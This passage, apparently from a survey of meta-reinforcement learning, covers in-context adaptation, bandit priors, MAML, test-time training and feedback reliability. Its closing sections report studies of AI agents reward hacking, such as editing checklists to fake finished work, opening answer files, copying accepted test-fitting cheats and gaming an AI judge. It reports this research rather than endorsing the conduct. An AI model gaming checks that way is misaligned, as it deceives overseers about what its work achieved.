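Few everyday jobs have all of these features. The robot cook described earlier may need an hour to make dinner. No program can check whether the food tastes good, and a burnt meal can't be turned back into its ingredients for another try. Without resets, an agent has to learn from its mistakes while continuing from the situation they created.

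ARC Prize simplified its games for different reasons. It made them turn-based to test reasoning instead of perception. The rules must be deterministic so that the engine can replay a recorded game exactly, which lets the designers check each game for bugs. The designers first used Unity, a commercial game engine, but replaced it because it was too slow for how quickly they were revising the games. Easy first levels take the place of instructions, and random play solves the first level of a game labelled ls20 about once in 355 tries.

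Even ARC-AGI-3's hidden goals are exact, and the player can be sure that a solution exists.

### Text needed no simplifying, but the next stage does

Developers train language models on books and web pages without simplifying them, because they can score each predicted word against the next word in the text. This scoring is as easy for a court judgment as for a nursery rhyme, so the subject matter can be as complicated as people's writing about it.

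Text also has properties that encourage a network to learn from context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied these properties in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the network to label. In the basic version, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. To test in-context learning, the researchers used new characters and reassigned their labels in each sequence.

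Several changes to the training data made the network rely more on its context:

- **Clustering.** The same character appeared several times in one sequence, much as an unusual name appears repeatedly in one news story and then not for months.
- **More characters.** Raising the number from 100 to 1,600 made each one rarer and harder to memorise.
- **Changing meanings.** A character could have different labels in different sequences, like a word with several senses.
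- **More varied images.** Drawings of the same character by different people worked better than identical copies.

The last result surprised the researchers because the change made the task harder. Harder recognition interfered with memorising more than with learning from context, so in this case a simpler task would have taught the network less about adapting.

In most of these experiments, the network either memorised or learned from context but couldn't do both well. It did both well when a few characters were very common and many were rare, in roughly the same proportions as words in natural languages. Real text has all of these properties naturally.

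Language models then go through reinforcement learning, where tasks need a way to score the result. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether answers are correct. Programming qualifies because tests can check the code. The paper adds that collecting knowledge and building such checks is expensive, so companies will start with the fields where this pays off. This stage can include very difficult tasks, such as formal proofs in mathematics, but it is much harder to include tasks that nobody can score automatically.

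The language-model experiments described earlier used tasks of this kind. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* trained its model on 512 instances of each of five games, including Minesweeper and Blackjack, all with fixed rules and clear winning conditions. The model was pretrained on text about a very wide range of subjects, but its training in trial-and-error learning used only these games.

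### Making more tasks

Researchers have tried to expand the supply of training tasks mainly by having language models write environments, by generating worlds as video, and by publishing very large sets of small tasks.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) was an early example of the first approach. Its language models write each task and its environment as code, which runs in a physics simulator. For each new task, the agent starts from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. This speeds up learning, but each task gets its own specialist agent, so no single agent learns how to learn across all of them. *OMNI-EPIC* also uses a robot with simple controls because it needs less practice than a more complex one.

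*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) combines environments written as code with PLR, which selects the environments the agent should revisit. Code can describe far more situations than a generator with a fixed list of shapes, colours and rules. But each environment still has to run in a simulator, and the model that writes the task must also write a test for success. A task such as comforting a child is easy to describe in words, but both the simulation and the test are hard to write.

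Video models can generate training worlds that nobody has to program. In August 2025, Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that a user can move through in real time. In November 2025, it presented SIMA 2, an agent based on its Gemini language model that follows instructions in 3D games, and tested it in worlds generated by Genie 3. These worlds offer much more visual variety than XLand. However, they stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and a video contains no score. DeepMind used Gemini to propose tasks for SIMA 2 and estimate how well it did them, so the scores are a model's judgment rather than exact measurements. A generated world may also behave inconsistently, and an agent could learn to rely on those errors.

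*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies PLR to imagined worlds and also varies the length of the attempts. PLR's score may be less reliable there than in an ordinary simulator. An agent's expectations can be wrong because it has more to learn, but also because the imagined world behaved inconsistently.

Large open task sets offer more control. XLand-MiniGrid, the grid version of XLand described earlier, comes with four standard sets of a million tasks each, ranging from "trivial" to "high" diversity. The rules and goals vary from task to task, and each reset puts the objects in new places, but the researcher chooses the room layout in advance. The environment's speed still depends on leaving out realistic images and continuous movement.

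*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses Banyan, a grid world with billions of possible tasks. In each task, an agent must combine and transform objects in the right order to make a target object. Researchers can separately vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe. Recipes have up to six levels, and every shorter recipe is part of a longer one, so the easy tasks form a built-in curriculum. The rules for combining objects are the same in every task, unlike in AdA's world, so an agent that has learned them in its weights doesn't need to discover them again.

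Seth and colleagues used Banyan to study agents that keep updating their weights as new sets of tasks arrive. More variety in the first set helped an agent start the second set near its previous level of success. Varying recipe structure also helped the agent improve on the first set while it trained on the second, but varying the maps or objects did not visibly do so.

Over a sequence of ten task sets, though, too much variety became a disadvantage. A little helped agents learn each new set, but with a lot, their success on new tasks levelled off while they kept improving on old ones. The same thing happened with larger networks, with different kinds of memory and in Kinetix, the physics puzzles from Vintix II's training. These results suggest that an agent trained on a very broad set of tasks may have trouble learning from later training that changes its weights. They don't contradict DeepMind's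 finding that a larger pool helps, because AdA's weights stay fixed after training.

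## What happens when a task lies outside the training distribution?

AdA's weights stay fixed during a new task, so everything it does there depends on its outer-loop training. This training lets it adapt quickly when the new task resembles its training tasks. On other tasks, AdA has no general learning algorithm to use unless training happened to produce one. The two-armed bandit is simple enough that we can calculate what can go wrong.

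### A bandit with the wrong prior

In the training tasks, one of the bandit's two arms, A and B, gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The best agent for those tasks tracks d, the number of results that favour A minus the number that favour B, and pulls whichever arm is ahead. Suppose this agent pulls A when d is zero and is now given a task where A gives a reward with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.95.

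The agent pulls A as long as d is zero or more, so d rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. A count that rises with probability p and falls with a smaller probability q has a q/p chance of ever dropping below its starting point, so the chance that d ever reaches −1 is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. In the remaining third of cases, the agent pulls A forever.

At −1 the agent switches to B. B wins 95% of the time, which pushes d further down, so the chance that d ever climbs back to zero is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If it does, the agent is back where it started. The probability P that it ends up on A for good therefore satisfies

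P = 1/3 + (2/3) × (1/19) × P, which gives P = 19/55, or about 35%.

An agent stuck on A loses 0.35 per pull on average, and more experience makes it more certain that A is the good arm. After 100 pulls of A with 60 wins and 40 losses, d is 20, and the agent's belief that A is the good arm is 9²⁰/(9²⁰ + 1), or almost exactly 1. An arm that paid 90% of the time would produce exactly 60 wins in 100 pulls only about once in 400 trillion tries. This poor fit doesn't lower the agent's belief, because Bayes' rule only compares the tasks that the agent considers possible, and "A pays 0.9" explains 60 wins far better than "A pays 0.1" does. Bayes' rule also multiplies each old probability by a new factor, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a task that the agent initially considered impossible.

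UCB1, the general method from the earlier bandit comparisons, makes no assumption about how the arms are related. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm. If UCB1 neglects B, B's n stays the same while ln t keeps growing, so B's score eventually overtakes A's. UCB1 therefore keeps testing both arms for ever, though it tests the worse one less and less often. By a rough calculation, it would lose about 22 in the first 1,000 pulls of the new task, compared with an average of about 120 for the trained agent. But on the original tasks, UCB1 would lose about 6 in 100 pulls, and the trained agent loses only 0.6.

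The agent can avoid this trap even with an inaccurate prior, as long as the prior gives the true task some probability. If the new task had made up 1% of training, about 13 pulls of A would on average have made it the most likely explanation. In a related result, Peleg, Pearl and Meir (2021) proved in *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update* that, for bandits whose payouts depend linearly on hidden parameters, an agent with a prior close enough to the true one performs nearly as well as an agent with the true prior. They used bell-shaped (Gaussian) priors, which don't rule out any value completely. Beck and colleagues likewise note that generalisation gets harder when test tasks fall outside the range that training could produce.

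A trained RL² network may not behave exactly like this ideal agent, since training doesn't determine how it responds to histories it would never have seen. But Laskin and colleagues' experiment with odd and even arms, described earlier, showed much the same failure in a real network.

### A tool that AdA did not use

AdA's failure on Spacer Tool, where the player must use one object to move another, may have a similar cause. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that this situation is "extremely rare in XLand". AdA's training tasks mostly reward finding out which objects to bring together, so the outer loop did little to train the agent to try pushing one object with another.

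The curriculum probably wouldn't have corrected this, since it gives low priority to tasks that AdA always fails. Rarity in training plausibly explains the failure, but this result on a single task doesn't prove it.

### New kinds of robot task

Meta-World is a larger test with 50 task families, such as closing a door or pulling a lever. All of them use the same simulated arm and the same observation and action spaces, so an agent can attempt every task. In the ML10 test, the agent trains on ten families and is then tested on five new ones. In ML45, it trains on 45 and is tested on the remaining five.

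Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested ECET, a Transformer that summarises each attempt and then combines the summaries. When they trained it only to push an object, it succeeded more than 80% of the time with new positions. On ML10, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on the task families it was trained on, but only about 35% of the time on new ones. On ML45, the figures were over 60% and about 40%. Shala and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still limited on completely different tasks because it relies on similarities between tasks.

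In October, *METTA* raised success on the new families to over 50% on both ML10 and ML45. That is a substantial improvement, but the agent still fails many attempts even though the arm, controls and observations are familiar.

Averages over five families also hide large differences between them. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) ranks seven methods on each family throughout training. Five of the seven have the same average rank on placing an object on a shelf, and six do on picking an object from a bin. Presumably the tied methods never succeeded at all, which would mean they found nothing to improve rather than that they adapted slowly.

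### Taking a new game for an old one

Language models train on a far wider range of material than AdA or ECET, but they can also put a new task in the wrong category. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings from 2026 of the two models playing its games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

Both models repeatedly explained new games as versions of old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. In ls20, the player must change a key until it matches the figure at the goal, but GPT-5.5 treated the game as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. In cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern, but GPT-5.5 drew on games about falling sand and flooding a board with colour. The models then wasted actions testing controls and effects that the new game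 didn't have.

Success can reinforce a mistaken belief. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was wrong, but the level was simple enough for the plan to work anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept using a version of the same theory. An agent stuck on arm A has a similar problem, because A wins 60% of the time and each win supports the wrong belief.

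However, these models had not ruled out the right answer as completely as the bandit agent had. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect that controlled the level, but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any.

The recordings leave some doubt about why the scores were low. The standard harness, which has poor memory, may be partly responsible. The official runs didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so its explanations came from separate runs in which researchers asked for more explicit descriptions.

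Some errors in a single failed game that appear to come from a fixed misunderstanding may be partly bad luck. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) took four points in failed games played by a Qwen3.8 model and let the model continue ten times from each. The model completed the level without help in 19 of the 40 continuations.

Aioanei and colleagues also compared the model with people on ls20. After first turning the key, nine of 18 human players turned it again before entering the goal, even when this undid a match they already had. An earlier version of their agent did the same in only one of four full-length games. Turning the key again uses extra actions, but it gives the player another look at a rule that later levels use. The researchers suggest that people keep investigating after they have found a way to win, but add that players may turn the key again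 for other reasons.

A model that tests its ideas more often does not necessarily perform better. After Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned their model, it checked its rules far more often but completed fewer held-out levels under the same time limits.

### Starting from better weights

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can, in principle, learn a task that nobody anticipated, because it keeps changing its weights in response to rewards. An obvious remedy is to let a meta-trained agent keep changing its weights too.

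MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, meta-learns only the starting point. For a task T, the inner loop takes an ordinary learning step from the shared starting weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_T(θ),

where L_T measures how badly the agent does on the task and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then adjusts θ to make the average of L_T(θ′) across the training tasks as small as possible. It is looking for weights from which one step, or a few, helps a lot. They don't need to perform well before that step.

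On an unfamiliar task, the inner loop is still a general learning algorithm, and the agent can keep updating for as long as its designer allows. This removes the fixed limit on what it can learn, but the extra updates use up some of the experience that meta-training was meant to save. MAML updates only after whole attempts, and a Meta-World attempt lasts up to 500 steps, so an update based on ten attempts can use 5,000 steps. If the starting point doesn't suit the task, the agent may need as many updates as an agent without meta-training.

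In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025), MAML succeeded on 21.0% of attempts on the training families and 13.2% on the new ones. Its success depended heavily on whether training had included something similar:

| New family | Success | Related training family |
|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | Open a door |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 20% | Sweep an object |
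| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer |
| Pull a lever | 0% | – |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0% | – |

Success on the new families was higher early in training and then declined as the weights became more specialised. MAML does better in the comparison by You and Kurniawati. On ML10, its average rank was 2.25 (1 is best), slightly better than 2.50 for their own method and ahead of 3.10 for RL², although their method had the highest overall success rate. So an agent that updates its weights can compete with newer methods on new families, but a few updates are far from enough to master them.

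### Why updates still need exploration

Changing the weights doesn't by itself make an agent try something new. In a bandit with two arms, suppose an agent chooses A with probability π(A) and B with probability π(B), both set by a single adjustable number. The average learning signal that a standard policy-gradient method gives this number is proportional to

π(A) × π(B) × (B's average reward − A's average reward).

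In the task where A's expected reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.95, the signal is about 0.09 if the agent chooses each arm half the time. If it chooses B only once in a thousand pulls, the signal is 250 times weaker, and if it never chooses B, the signal is zero. An agent trained to choose A almost every time could therefore keep updating its weights for a very long time without improving. The same applies to a robot arm that never pulls the lever and so never receives the reward for pulling it.

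Fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids this problem because a person or another agent has already found the solution. DAMI, the imitation-learning method in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), was fine-tuned on a few examples and then succeeded on 56.8% of attempts at new ML10 tasks and 37.5% at new ML45 tasks, compared with 87.2% and 79.1% on its training tasks. Demonstrations save the robot a good deal of trial and error, but only on tasks that someone can already perform. More demonstrations may keep improving its performance, but they don't give it a way to discover improvements on its own.

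### Learning from predictions during the test

In test-time training, the agent predicts part of its own experience, compares the prediction with what happened, and updates some or all of its weights before continuing. Because this learning signal doesn't depend on reward, the agent can make these updates at every step, even in a task where it has never earned a reward.

METTA does this with a small memory network, f. A learned transformation turns each observation into two vectors, k and v, and f takes a learning step to reduce ½‖f(k) − v‖², the error in predicting v from k. The outer loop learns the transformation and starting weights that make these updates useful. The memory network resets before each attempt, and a short summary of each attempt carries information to the next.

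With these updates turned off, METTA did much worse in a maze with a reward only at the goal. On a pushing task with a hidden target, it started much lower and was still behind the full version after 25 attempts. But the updates made little difference on ML10, where the agent can see the target and mainly has to work out what kind of task it faces, so they can't explain much of METTA's success on new ML10 families. They seem to help an agent gather hidden information about a task it knows how to perform more than they help it learn a new skill, perhaps because the updates themselves are a product of training on familiar families.

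### How many examples does a new rule take?

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly weight updates can teach a network an unfamiliar rule. The network, WARC, has 35 million weights and predicts the next frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game from the last three frames and actions. It was trained on recordings of people playing about two thirds of the 25 public games and tested on recordings of the others. After every action, WARC took 20 learning steps on its experience of the game so far.

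Copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of the cells right, because most cells don't change. Onoda and colleagues therefore used the games' code to find which cells each rule changed, and scored only those cells. They covered 69 rules that recur during play, such as a tile that rotates objects, and counted each occurrence as one exposure. They considered a rule learned when the average accuracy over all exposures so far reached 70% and stayed there.

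WARC learned one rule in five within ten exposures, half within 36 and 62% within 100. The table compares it with three altered versions.

| Version | Accuracy over first 10 exposures | Accuracy over first 100 | Rules never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 53.1% | 73.8% | 31.4% |
| Weights frozen during the test | 17.5% | 18.4% | 95.7% |
| Recurrent memory instead of updates | 21.5% | 23.8% | 85.5% |
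| Updates but no earlier training | 16.4% | 36.8% | 75.8% |

The frozen network stopped improving after a few exposures, while the network that updated its weights kept getting better. So test-time training restored continued learning here, at least for predicting what actions do. Earlier training on other games still roughly doubled accuracy over 100 exposures. Prior experience can therefore speed up learning without fixing in advance what the network can learn.

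WARC partly generalized what it learned. After seeing a rule in one recording, it could predict the rule's effects in situations that recording had not shown. Its predictions were better when a familiar move happened in a new place than when an object moved in a new direction or a click affected a new object.

It was also slow and took a lot of computation. Thirty-six exposures to one rule can take many more than 36 actions, because most actions trigger other rules. A game of 1,000 actions needs 20,000 learning steps. Onoda and colleagues point out that people can learn to play an unfamiliar game within minutes or a few hundred actions.

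Better predictions led to only slightly better play. Onoda and colleagues combined WARC with a program that explores by choosing untried actions, and used WARC to pick the actions with the most novel predicted results. The program's action-efficiency score rose from 0.17% to 0.52%, or to 0.21% with the weights frozen. Even with perfect predictions, it scored only 1.44% and completed no levels in four of the 20 games.

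One reason is that the agent has to discover the goal as well as the rules. A movement rule may apply dozens of times in a level, but the winning condition is met only once. WARC gets no second example of it before the next level begins, and weight updates can't make up for that.

### Are new tasks made of familiar parts?

Supporters of broad training counter that useful tasks share parts, such as doors, containers, keys and instructions. If the training distribution is broad enough, they say, a task that looks new will usually be a new combination of parts the agent has already learned to handle, so the agent won't need to learn anything from scratch.

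Broader training would solve the problem for the bandit. If the agent had trained on Duan and colleagues' bandits, where each arm's payout probability could be anything from 0 to 1, a pair of arms with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 would be an ordinary task. But results from arm A would no longer provide any information about arm B, so the agent would have to test each arm separately.

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a network to predict what happens in a simple grid world, one mechanism at a time, and then tested it on pairs of mechanisms it had never seen together. With its weights fixed, the network predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly when it had no examples in its context and 69.3% when it had 256. Examples also helped when the mechanisms were familiar but had new settings, such as a stronger force.

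Then the researchers added a gate that blocks horizontal movement, a rule that had not been part of training. More context improved the network's overall accuracy but worsened its predictions in cases where the gate should have blocked a move. The network often predicted that objects would pass straight through. As with the bandit agent on arm A, extra evidence strengthened an explanation that left out the relevant factor.

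Robot results fit this pattern fairly well. MAML did best on closing a door after practising opening one, and most of Vintix II's successes on held-out tasks were variations on its training tasks. Spacer Tool is harder to reconcile with the reply. AdA can carry and push objects, as the task requires, but it had hardly ever needed to use one object on another. If an agent can fail at a new combination of skills it already has, then broad coverage has to include ways of combining skills as well.

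The errors of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 point to a different problem. Their training text included an enormous number of games, which gave them more wrong explanations to choose from as well as more right ones. Astra's later success on the secret games is the best evidence for the reply, because it shows that a broadly trained model can sort through those explanations quickly. But it is unclear how much of that success came from broad training rather than practice on similar games.

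The reply is also hard to refute unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as a part. Otherwise, someone can explain any result afterward by saying that training did or didn't include all the necessary parts. *Scaling to Adapt* avoids this problem by defining its mechanisms in advance, though only in very simple worlds. WARC's poor results with frozen weights don't settle the matter either, because training covered only 16 or 17 games at a time. Onoda and colleagues leave open whether training on a much wider variety would let a network learn new rules from context alone.

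## Where does the feedback come from after training?

An agent can work out a new rule by observing what its actions do, but it needs a reward or some other signal of success to tell whether the result is what anyone wanted. In most experiments so far, a program supplied this signal during testing as well as training.

| System | What it receives on a new task | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
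| RL² | Observations, and a reward after every action | Which actions bring reward |
| AdA | Images, the goal in code, and a reward on every frame that meets the goal | How to reach the goal, including any hidden rules |
| LaMer | The state of the game, and whether each attempt succeeded | What went wrong in a failed attempt |
| ARC-AGI-3 player | The grid, and a sign that a level is complete | The goal and the rules |

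The ARC-AGI-3 player gets the least feedback, but that feedback is always correct. All four kinds of feedback are also immediate and take almost no resources to obtain. Dong and colleagues point out that rewards must also have a consistent meaning across tasks if an agent is to carry its way of learning from one to the next.

For many useful tasks, success is slow, expensive or hard to judge. A person has to taste what a robot cook makes, and a farmer who tries a new fertiliser waits a season for the result. Fast adaptation reduces the number of judgements an agent needs. A person might taste ten soups for an agent that adapts quickly, but nobody will taste 10,000 for one that learns from scratch. However, each verdict is only as reliable as the taster, and random mistakes average out less over ten verdicts than over thousands.

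### Ten soups and an unreliable taster

Suppose one soup recipe in ten is good, and the cook tries up to ten different recipes, stopping when the taster approves one. If the taster is always right, the cook finds a good recipe with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Now suppose the taster is wrong one time in five. The taster approves a good recipe with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Because bad recipes are so common, most approvals go to them:

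P(good, given one approval) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

The cook could be more careful and settle on a recipe only after three approvals in a row, though remaking it uses up attempts. Each approval multiplies the odds that the recipe is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the probability is 31% after one approval, 64% after two and 88% after three.

| Taster | When the cook settles on a recipe | Good recipe | Bad recipe | None chosen |
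|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | After one approval | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Wrong one time in five | After one approval | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| Wrong one time in five | After three approvals in a row | 28% | 4% | 68% |

Caution prevents nearly all the bad choices but doesn't make success within ten attempts any more likely. The careful cook would need about 30 attempts to reach the 65% chance of success it could have in ten with a perfect taster.

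An agent also has to learn to check its feedback. If its rewards in training were always right, a single approval or rejection settled whether an answer was correct, so the outer loop gave it no incentive to check. On a new task with an unreliable judge, such an agent may discard the right answer after one mistaken rejection.

Checking an agent's output repeatedly helps only if the evaluator's errors are random. An evaluator with a consistent bias will approve the same bad output every time if the bias favors it, and those approvals will reinforce the agent's mistake.

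### Comparing instead of scoring

People often find it easier to say which of two results is better than to score either one. Dong and colleagues trained agents on such preferences and tested two kinds of comparison. The agents also adapt to a new task from preferences alone.

In the first, the judge compares two possible actions at each step. Training raises the following quantity, where a⁺ is the preferred action in state s, a⁻ is the other action, and D is the set of comparisons from the task:

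log σ(β [log P(a⁺ | s, D) − λ log P(a⁻ | s, D)]).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β is a scaling factor, and λ is between 0 and 1, so that training mainly raises the probability of preferred actions. Otherwise the network could satisfy the comparisons by making a⁻ less likely and spreading probability over many other poor actions.

In the second kind, the judge compares two complete attempts. One network learns to estimate rewards for individual steps so that the preferred attempt gets the higher total. A second network then uses these estimates in place of real rewards.

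The tests used the Dark Room, with the same goal split as for DPT, and a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space, with 45 training targets and five new ones. On each new task, the agent received at most three recorded attempts with preferences. With step-by-step comparisons, it matched DPT in the Dark Room when the recordings were high quality and did worse otherwise. On the robot arm, it consistently beat DPT, even though DPT had rewards and had trained on action labels. Comparisons of whole attempts gave weaker results, but on the robot arm the agent still improved on poor or mediocre recorded behaviour and considerably outperformed a standard algorithm that had practised each test task for 1,000 attempts.

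Even three recorded attempts can require a lot of judging. A Dark Room attempt lasts 100 steps, so judging every step takes 100 comparisons. A judge who can reliably pick the better action at every step also almost knows how to do the task. In the experiments, the labels came from each action's advantage, a measure of how good the action is if the agent acts optimally afterwards. For the robot arm, the researchers had to estimate the advantage from an agent already trained on the task.

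The simulated judge made only random mistakes. When comparing two whole attempts, it preferred the first with probability σ(G₁ − G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are their hidden returns, so it was wrong about one time in five when the returns differed by 1.4 and almost never when they differed by 10. Feedback from a person with a consistent bias would be a harder test.

Dong and colleagues also tried language models as judges in the Dark Room. Several small Qwen2.5 models did poorly because they couldn't count how often the player had been at the goal, while GPT-4.1 got all 100 comparisons right. But the prompt included the goal's position, so a short program could have judged the comparisons instead. The method also relies on comparisons collected beforehand, so the agent can't ask for the one that would help it most. This leaves out the exploration that RL² learned.

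### Learning without doing too much damage

Some attempts are costly because of what happens during them. A robot that learns where the furniture is by bumping into it may eventually navigate well, but the bumps still count. Moeini and colleagues therefore give their agent a second signal, a cost after each action, along with a budget δ that the user sets. The goal is to

maximise the expected total return over all attempts, with the expected cost of every attempt at most δ.

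The limit applies from the first attempt, when the agent knows least. Their method, SCARED, trains a Transformer across many tasks by reinforcement learning and feeds it the rewards, the costs and the budget remaining in the current attempt. Training maximises

total return − λ × (the sum, over attempts, of any cost above δ).

The penalty weight λ grows while any attempt is over budget. An attempt within budget adds no penalty, so the agent gains nothing from being more cautious than the user asked.

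One test was a 9 × 9 Dark Room with 25 invisible obstacles. The agent starts in the middle. Stepping on an obstacle gives a reward of −1, and reaching the invisible goal gives +1 and ends the attempt. The goal and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in testing, so the agent couldn't simply interpolate between layouts it had practised.

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over repeated attempts, both in this room and in simulated robot tasks. Nearly all attempts stayed within budget, and a larger budget led to bolder behaviour and higher returns. A version of Algorithm Distillation trained on recordings of a safe learning algorithm also improved in the room, but more slowly, despite using about four times as much experience and a network four times as large. Two methods that updated their weights during the test failed to learn safe behaviour.

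SCARED makes exploration safer, but it needs more feedback than RL² because harm has to be measured as well as success. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the budget may take expert knowledge and that the method can't protect against hazards missing from the cost signal. The budget limits only the average cost, so a single attempt can exceed it. The agent also locates invisible obstacles by hitting them, which is acceptable if it bumps a table but not if it falls down the stairs.

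### When the feedback rewards the wrong thing

An agent that adapts quickly to feedback can also adapt quickly to flaws in that feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It can develop during training, but language models can also learn it in context.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) showed this with single OpenAI models that had several attempts at a task. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward and had to reflect on how to do better, much as LaMer does. In one task, the only way to score well was to edit a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Among the other three models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. The experiment shows that reflection can uncover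 a rare form of cheating, but it gives little evidence of how often models would cheat if honest work could also score well.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten games of Wordle in a row, with each model remembering its earlier games. The models could win honestly, but they could also search a set of files, one of which contained the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first opened the answer file, and after that they almost always cheated again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this set-up.

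This is the same pattern of improvement that the trial-and-error experiments tested for, in which the model explores, finds something that works and repeats it. Calling it cheating is slightly contentious because the basic instructions gave only the rules of the game and didn't forbid reading files. But in separate tests on single games, Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban reduced cheating without eliminating it. In most cases, models also cheated more as the games got harder, which is when honest attempts bring the least reward.

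### Copying an accepted cheat

Vaid (2026) measured how much a single approval can change a model's behaviour in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

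Agents cheated even without a teammate. Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the record and presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. Without any example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. For comparison, 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and weren't given that sentence.

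The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Most of what the agent had learned was therefore in its context.

Judging cheats more accurately after the fact helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated, nearly all after seeing the cheat marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method, and that rejecting it removes only the permission. Warnings also had less effect than approval. After another agent warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but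 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that the system had accepted, so a model can adapt in context without adopting whatever the system accepts. The tasks gave models an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because honest code always failed, and they covered only programming.

### Can an agent learn when to doubt its feedback?

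Replacing an exact test with an AI judge makes more tasks possible to score, but it also gives agents new errors to exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system whose agent was supposed to find defects. The system raised its score by adopting wording that suited its AI judge, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. More judgments from the same judge would only have reinforced this error.

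Bad feedback can also mislead a model that isn't trying to cheat. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models revise a program over eight rounds and showed them one failed test each round. For each problem, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests, so both were wrong. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote fewer correct programs after revising than before. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a wrong test, then change it back when it saw a correct one. For most models, the most common error was to conclude that they had misunderstood the problem and solve a different one.

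The outer loop can teach some resistance to this. Chen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on accurate test results only. On the problems with wrong tests, its share of correct programs fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over the eight rounds. Another version, trained on a mixture of accurate and wrong results, improved by 2.8 percentage points, to 50.5%. The number of errors they classified as reward hacking fell from 855 to 85.

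To train the second version, the researchers needed correct hidden tests, so that they could reward the model for right answers even when the visible results were wrong. A designer who can't reliably judge answers to the training tasks couldn't use this method. The second version also did slightly worse on a separate set of problems where the feedback was accurate, apparently because after training it acted on feedback too rarely.

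## What does the advance training cost, and when does it pay for itself?

The correct hidden tests used by Chen and colleagues, AdA's task generator and the demonstrators for Vintix II all require resources before the agent meets its first new task. Whether fast adaptation saves anything overall depends on how many new tasks follow.

### The break-even point

Let C be the cost of the advance training, c the cost of each new task after it, and c₀ the cost of learning the same task without it. Over N tasks, the meta-trained agent costs C + Nc and starting from scratch each time costs Nc₀. The two totals are equal when

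N = C / (c₀ − c).

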